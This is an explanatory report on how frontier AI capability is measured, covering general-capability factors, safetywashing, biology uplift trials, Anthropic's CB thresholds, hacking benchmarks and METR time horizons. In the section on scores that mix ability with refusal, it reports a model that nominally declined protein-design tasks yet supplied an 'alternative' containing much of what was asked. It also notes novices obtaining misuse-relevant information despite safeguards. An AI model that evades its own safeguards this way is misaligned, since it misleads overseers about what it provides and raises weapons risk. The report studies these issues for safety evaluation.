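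The available checks suggest that near-copies are not the main source of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac used increasingly strict rules to cut their 3,862 models to samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591, and all three gave very similar results. However, their strictest rule compared names and sizes, so it would miss relatives with different names. When Zhu kept one configuration per base model, the first factor's share rose to 90.2%. In the same sample, removing the effect of release date lowered that share by 24 points. The safer conclusion is that near-copies make the estimates look more precise than they are.

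### A factor across models is not a faculty inside one

Cities with more dentists also have more bakeries and cinemas. One factor, city size, would explain most of the variation in all three, but opening a bakery wouldn't increase the number of dentists. Likewise, a general factor in benchmark scores describes how models differ from one another, and it can't show whether improving one skill in a particular model would improve the rest.

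Krakauer takes this distinction from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists separate the general factor as a statistical pattern from the general factor as a cause. The pattern can arise without a single cause. In one theory, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small abilities. In another, abilities strengthen each other as they develop. AI scores could also correlate for other reasons, such as overlapping training text and companies working on every popular benchmark at once.

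Model size may also help explain the general factor. Kearns found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on it. But this factor may not be robust. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for their flattening near 0% and 100%, two factors of similar weight (41% and 37%) replaced it, even before model size entered the analysis. Zhu tried a similar rescaling on different data, and it strengthened the first factor. The number of factors a study finds depends partly on how it scales the scores.

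Krakauer argues for specialization beneath the general factor, because 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, after he removed the first component. Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The first component in his data is almost a plain average of the five scores, and a model's deviations from its own average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests is below it on others. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

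The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative. The two hardest tests, competition mathematics and graduate science, still correlated positively with each other, as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks. Krakauer also reports that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among the reasoning models that followed. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is a reason to repeat the analysis with more data.

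### Which safety tests follow general capability

If most differences between models lie along one dimension, a test labeled "safety" may measure that dimension too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' safety scores, all arranged so that higher meant safer.

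| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get around safeguards | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
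| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They recommend reporting each new safety test's correlation with capability.

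A high correlation with capability doesn't make a truthfulness test invalid, because stronger models may repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues argue that a problem that shrinks as models grow needs less specialized research than one that persists or gets worse. But their 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to systems hundreds of times larger, so the table can't show how closely truthfulness would follow capability among models of similar strength.

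The choice of metric matters as much as the subject. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same in tests of AI agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with scores on MMLU and GPQA. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behavior in records of agents at work. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. This second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, which shows how far a small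 sample can mislead.

A program that answers "unsafe" for every record also scores 0.69 on R-Judge's official metric, higher than five of the 21 models.

The benchmarks could not replace one another. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and last at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm gives a high safety score to a model that fails at the task as well as to one that refuses it, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more general knowledge tended to be somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). More knowledgeable models also tended to do better on ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60).

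### Whether a rising index forecasts dangerous skills

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want many of them and developers pay to improve them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it beat the best human Go players and could do nothing else. Early language models look more like the deep world because they overtook specialized programs on many language tasks after training on general web text.

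In the deep world, nobody can build a much better research assistant without also building a better assistant for weapons makers, so a rising index is an early warning for every dangerous skill. In the contingent world, danger depends on what developers train for. The index could rise for years because of gains in office work while some harmful skills did not improve, and another skill could improve sharply while the index hardly changed.

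Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be to find an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and check whether it improves along with other skills, but outsiders don't know what models were trained on.

The WMDP results are the most direct evidence that dangerous knowledge has risen with general capability. Ai2 found nearly the same relationship in 100 other models. Both results come from older models that varied widely in strength, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions are much like those in the general tests. The results therefore show that models with higher general scores also answer more questions about dangerous topics correctly, but not that an index can forecast what someone could do with a model's help.

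Even when the index correlates strongly with a test, a model's score can differ from what the index predicts. Suppose scores on a test of some dangerous skill have a standard deviation of 15 points, a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 60%, and the index predicts 50% for a new model. The prediction's typical error is 15 × √(1 − r²) points, where r is the correlation between the index and the test.

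| Correlation between index and skill | Typical error of the forecast | Chance that the model is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 11.0 points | 18% |
| 0.90 | 6.5 points | 6% |

These figures assume a bell curve and a new model that resembles the old ones. A change in training methods could make the errors larger in either direction. Heavy training on computer use may make a model better at hacking than forecast, while removing hazardous biology from the training text may make it worse than forecast in that area.

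The size of a rise in the index is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, whose intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model. A ten-point rise from 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a ten-point rise from 160, and neither is a fixed step towards a capability threshold.

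## Biology tests and the judgement of dangerous capability

Developers and outside groups also test directly for dangerous skills, because general ability is only a rough guide to them. In biology, the worry is that a system could help someone make a biological weapon. Making one would take many steps, and an average over test questions can misrepresent the danger even if every question is sound.

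### Weak steps and strong routes

Suppose a harmful project has five necessary steps. With help from one hypothetical system, a user has a 95% chance of success on each of four steps and a 30% chance on the fifth, for an average of 82%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.95⁴ × 0.30, or 24%. A second system that gives the user an 82% chance on every step has the same average, but the chance of completing the project is 37%. Even if the first system made success certain on the other four steps, the user's chance of completing the project would be only 30%.

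The opposite holds when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose one system gives a user a 62% chance of success on one of five routes and 2% on each of the others, an average of 14%, while a second system gives 14% on all five. A user who knows which route is best succeeds 62% of the time with the first system and 14% with the second. Trying every route would narrow the gap, to 65% with the first and 53% with the second.

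For a given average, then, unevenness makes a chain of steps less likely to succeed and a choice of routes more likely to.

The result also depends on who is using the system. If the user is a trained scientist who manages the fifth step 90% of the time without help, the uneven system's chance on the five-step project rises from 24% to 73%, while the even system's rises only from 37% to 41%. So an expert can make the uneven system the more dangerous of the two, even though it is the safer one when a novice uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this to a ladder. Expertise, money and equipment are rungs that some people already have, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

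Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, recommend that a benchmark's tasks correspond to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate the chance of completing the whole pathway. Their benchmark has three tasks for AI agents and covers only part of such a pathway. On the two tasks with well-documented methods, at least one model got a perfect score in all ten runs. The models did worst on the third task, which has no published method. Experienced biologists averaged between 20% and 33% on the three tasks, and every model beat the median biologist on all of them. If all three tasks were necessary steps, the weakest result would matter most, and an average would partly hide it.

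### What the common tests ask

Three tests appear most often in developers' biology evaluations, according to Epoch AI's analysis of eight companies, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). The table shows what each test covers and its status in June 2025.

| Test | What it asks | Human experts | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge related to weapons | 60% | Largely saturated |
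| LAB-Bench | Research-assistant skills, such as reading figures and checking protocols | Separate baselines for its parts | Largely saturated |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories | 22.1% | Not saturated |

Here "saturated" means that models scored close to perfect and above the experts, which is a looser sense than in the saturation index.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to check whether a model had "unlearned" hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports a 60% expert baseline and a score of about 87% for OpenAI's o1.

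FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure whether AI could be a useful research assistant, not whether it was dangerous. In one part, models must find mistakes planted in published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, is closer to the actual concern. Many of its 322 questions depend on know-how that people usually pick up in the lab, and its makers tried to write questions that can't be answered by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. It is a much better test than the virology questions in MMLU, more than half of which are faulty.

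The experts' score of 22.1% understates their knowledge. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the test-taker picks out all the correct ones. If there are five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets 22% of the questions right. A score of 52% requires about 88% accuracy per statement. The models therefore lead the experts by about 14 points on individual statements, compared with 30 on whole questions.

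Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, because answering questions is very different from making a weapon. Knowledge tests were therefore mainly useful for ruling out danger, and they can't do that once models pass them. Ho and Berg concluded that the published evaluations did not show that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because nobody could rule out that possibility. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) took a stronger position in its title.

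A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' reports against a reporting standard called STREAM, which asks for a comparison such as the performance of human experts. A published threshold can be unclear too. In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4, the warning level was five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people had scored 25%, which put the warning level at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%.

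### RAND's analysis of single tasks

In August 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, returned to these benchmarks and examined them task by task. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined item response theory with a classification of what the tasks represent to study what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. It found that many tasks no longer provide information about current models, while a set of harder ones still separates them. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

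The tasks that all models solve make such gains look small in the average score, as in the invented exam where every system solved 800 of the 1,000 items. If the tasks that still separate models are also the ones closest to real harm, the average understates the gains that matter most.

The second half of RAND's finding depends more on judgement than the first. Item response theory can show which tasks are difficult for models, but people have to decide which ones are relevant to a real threat. A task can also be difficult because its answer key is wrong or because it asks for an obscure fact. So the analysis is strong evidence that a mean over all the tasks is out of date, but weaker evidence about how much closer the newer models come to enabling harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, similarly argues that capability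 scores need converting into estimates of risk before they can inform high-stakes decisions.

### Novices at a computer

One step towards such an estimate is to test people using the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some worked with several leading AI models from 2025 and others with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

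Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts, who had no AI, on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

A ratio like 4.16 is hard to interpret on its own, because it can describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The sample was also small. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training mostly did one programming task each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the interval starts at 2.63, so it would be hard to explain away the whole effect.

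The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, because the novices asked the wrong questions or didn't recognise the right answers. A benchmark run on the model alone doesn't measure how well people can use it.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices with real laboratory equipment. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to work with leading AI models or with only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in 2025 to attempt five standard laboratory tasks, which together represented a longer virology workflow. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

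The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate the researchers had planned for, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

So few people finished that the trial gave little information about its main measure. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people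 without it.

A gain on one step can be undetectable in the final result. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about 1.25 times as often as people without it. If that advantage had carried through unchanged and the other steps had stayed as hard as before, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or from five people in 77 to six, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

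The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attempt would face, such as acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### How both results can be right

A fourfold gain at a computer and almost no gain in a laboratory look contradictory, especially since both studies used models from about the same time. In a chain of independent steps, a fourfold improvement on one step should improve the final result fourfold. That didn't happen in the laboratory, and the most likely reason is that AI mostly gave novices something they could already get.

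SecureBio wrote its virology questions so that an internet search would not answer them, so a novice without AI has little chance of answering them. But standard laboratory methods are easy to find online. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how a technique should look. A test question also includes the relevant details, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the advice makes sense.

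The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials on a task that required choosing specific ones. People with AI ordered materials sooner than people without it, but they didn't order the right ones more often.

CSIS discusses the trial alongside a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. An odds ratio of 4.7 means a smaller increase in the probability of success. For example, if 20% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, 54% would be able to with it, or 2.7 times as many. The study tested whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out.

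Both novice studies used 2025 models, and people have had more practice with AI since, so the results don't show how much today's models would help novices. They also don't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who can check its answers and already have the practical skills. Misuse by trained scientists is already a concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

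### Scores that mix ability with refusal

SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The newer version got these results on four tests of knowledge:

| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory methods | 56.2% | 0% |
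| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with viruses of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one expert on the last test who had answered only two questions. Scores on these tests can still rise, but the human baseline no longer helps to distinguish one model from the next.

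Refusals make comparisons between models harder still. On the pathogen test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the remaining questions right. Its score is 45.5% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. Neither figure measures what someone could get from the model after persuading it to answer. The 70% could be too high or too low, because the refused questions probably differ from the others.

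SecureBio also found that, on a set of tasks involving protein-design software, the new model often declined and then offered an "alternative" that contained much of what the task had asked for. On several of these tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts in which it had agreed to help. An evaluator who counted refusals as safe behaviour would have overestimated its safety. SecureBio thought that the model's tendency to give general answers probably limits how much it helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its high-level guidance.

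### How Anthropic judges its thresholds

Once models outscore experts on biology tests, a developer needs another way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

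Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged Claude Mythos 5 this way in June 2026, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can give such help and still be below CB-2, just as the uneven system is most useful to someone who can cover its weak step.

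In September, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 mostly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had been disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This is a weakest-step rule, because excellent results elsewhere don't make up for a disqualifying weakness. The rule is better suited to judging whether a model can replace an expert, who needs all the skills at once, than to judging how much it helps a team of experts.

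Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, includes exercises in which experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main results. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

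The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while the feasibility of the best plans stayed low. Anthropic gave more weight to feasibility, which is the right choice if poor judgement is the weakest step. But the time estimates and the participants' statements are impressions, and no comparison group did the same work unaided.

The thresholds also determine who gets which version of the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

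### Would such tests catch a sudden rise?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. He expects a model to eventually overcome the failures that hold current ones back, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch this in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 judgement, points to the judgement's dependence on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Expert exercises are more realistic than question sets, but they are slow and small, so a developer can't repeat them for every version of a model in training.

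The five-step project shows why a steady rise in scores is poor reassurance. Here are three successive versions of an invented system:

| | Four steps, each | Fifth step | Average | All five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 12% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 30% | 82% | 24% |
| Version 3 | 95% | 90% | 94% | 73% |

Each upgrade raises the average by 12 points. The first also raises the chance of completing the project by 12 points, but the second raises it by 49 because it fixes the weak step. Anyone who extrapolated from the average or from the first upgrade would have expected a chance of about 36% after the second.

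An evaluator who tracked the fifth step separately would see the change at once, but only if someone had identified that step as the weak one and had a test that could be run on every version. Anthropic has named a candidate, the model's poor judgement about what is new and what matters, but measuring it currently requires expert graders.

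## Hacking tests and long autonomous tasks

A computer can usually check whether a hacking attempt worked, whereas judging a biology plan takes an expert, so evaluators can run hacking tests often and cheaply. Leading models now pass so many of these tests that the results are much better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't.

### Evidence of ability and evidence of limits

A single success shows that a system can do a task, so a test on which a model scores near the maximum is still good evidence of ability. Safety policies often require evidence of limits as well. A company that releases a model without its strongest safeguards has to argue that the model is below a capability threshold, and only failures can support that argument.

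If a system fails 20 times in a row on one kind of task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 14%. If it succeeds 20 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that the rate is above about 86%, but the result doesn't show how much harder a task it could do.

Test results can understate a system's ability when evaluators give it too little computing time or poor tools, and overstate that ability when the training data contained a published solution, as probably happened on SWE-bench Verified.

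### From hidden text to whole networks

Most early hacking tests were short puzzles. The makers hid a piece of text, called a flag, in a deliberately insecure program, and an AI system passed by finding it. The best scores on Cybench, a widely used benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular is a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

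OpenAI's set of professional-level challenges is closer still to its ceiling. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3%, under a rule that counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If every challenge were equally hard, a 24% chance of success per attempt would be enough for that score. The rule suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the score doesn't mean the model is reliable.

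David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that his company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has a reason to call the public tests inadequate, but the scores also suggest that they are.

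The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts 95 short tasks into four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and cryptography. The hardest level still separated models in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model first completed an expert-level task only in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

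Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack needs many in sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Two examples are "The Last Ones", a company network with 32 steps, and "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system with seven.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although it had scored slightly higher than an earlier version of Mythos Preview on the expert-level tasks. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time.

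Counting completed steps measures progress more finely than counting completed attacks, and it shows how much a result depends on the budget. Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader on Cooling Tower among the models tested at two token budgets. It averaged 0.1 of the seven steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, compared seven models and found that performance rose with computing budget without reaching a plateau. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence of a limit on AI capability. So is a failure by one generation of models, since Mythos Preview finished the whole range a few months after Opus 4.6 came out.

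The ranges also leave out some of what makes real attacks hard. Their networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access. Finishing a range shows that a model can carry out many steps in sequence, but not that it could get through a defended company network. AISI is building new ranges with active defences.

### Testing against real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, tests whether models can hack real phones, databases, networks and other software with their normal protections in place. Nobody plants a weakness or tells the model where to look. Every model starts from the same position with the same objective, and a hidden marker in the system confirms success.

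Irregular rates each challenge's expected difficulty as easy, medium, hard or elite before testing, then revises the rating based on how models perform. It also records partial progress, such as finding a real weakness without reaching the objective. In the first evaluations, models solved some challenges, made partial progress on others, and found previously unknown weaknesses in several products, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. On one phone, a model gained unauthorised access to private information. Irregular says that newer generations of models made measurable gains, but it has not published scores by model or difficulty level.

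Solving a FrontierCyber challenge is strong evidence of ability, because a model can't remember the solution to a weakness that nobody knew about. Failures are harder to interpret because Irregular doesn't know in advance whether a challenge can be solved. A challenge that no model solves may be very hard or may have no solution, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges. The target systems also change as their makers repair them, so two models' results are comparable only if Irregular tested both on the same version at the same time.

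A developer can decide that a model *has* crossed a threshold without any of these failures, because successes are enough to justify that decision, though not the opposite one. In September, for example, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

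### How METR's time horizon works

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR summarizes an AI agent's results on many tasks as a length of time, called a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

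The curve has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with a horizon of 2 hours and k = 1:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Neither figure says how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

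A horizon is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Expecting it to succeed half the time on each of these tasks would therefore be wrong for most of them.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimated the relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

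### When there are too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. An agent that solves 90% of 8-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 72 hours if its success rate falls slowly with task length (k = 1), but only 24 hours if it falls faster (k = 2). Without tasks that take people a day or more, nobody can tell which is right.

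Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. The human times for long tasks are often guesses. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the whole suite.

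The analysis also starts to affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

AISI had the same trouble when it applied the method to its short hacking tasks. Only six of them take experts 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes comparisons over time possible, but the results understate what a model can do, so they would be a poor basis for claims about the most a well-funded attacker could achieve.

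On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

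The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which could turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92.

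### A week of coding and an hour of research

METR's original tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result, as in its study of software maintainers.

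The November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Training models this way to choose research directions is much harder, because the results may take months to appear.

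*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of this kind with figures from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's general index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as those Google found on its staff's work. Part of that gap may come from converting an index into a time horizon rather than from METR's measurements. But if the ratio were roughly right, a model credited with a 33-hour horizon would manage only about an hour of a researcher's ordinary work.

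### Can benchmarks still set an upper limit?

By April 2026, some evaluators were arguing that fixed benchmarks might soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities. Models were passing new tests within months, and harder tests cost more to make. Having two experts each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

Rapid progress makes the problem worse. If horizons double every four months and a test takes eight months to build, a task four times as long as the model's horizon at the start will only match it when the test is ready. On the most pessimistic forecast, no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier can rule out dangerous capabilities by the middle of 2027.

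One reply is that good tests are still possible for anyone willing to pay for them. METR's November update supports this, since METR found tasks that models still fail. Evaluators can also use unsolved problems, giving the same batch to several models at once before any solution can reach the training data. But each problem can be used only once, and success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, is weak evidence of success in work that needs judgement.

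Reliable failure at one step that an attacker can't avoid is enough to limit the danger from an AI, even if it succeeds at every other step. The weak step in a biological project is an example. But it is hard to know that the step is necessary and that no helper or other tool can do it instead.

The alternatives to benchmarks also have weaknesses. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers, who said it couldn't. They know the work well, but outsiders have reason to doubt a company's survey of its own staff. Trials with people measure the effect that matters most, but the sessions alone took eight weeks in the biology laboratory trial.

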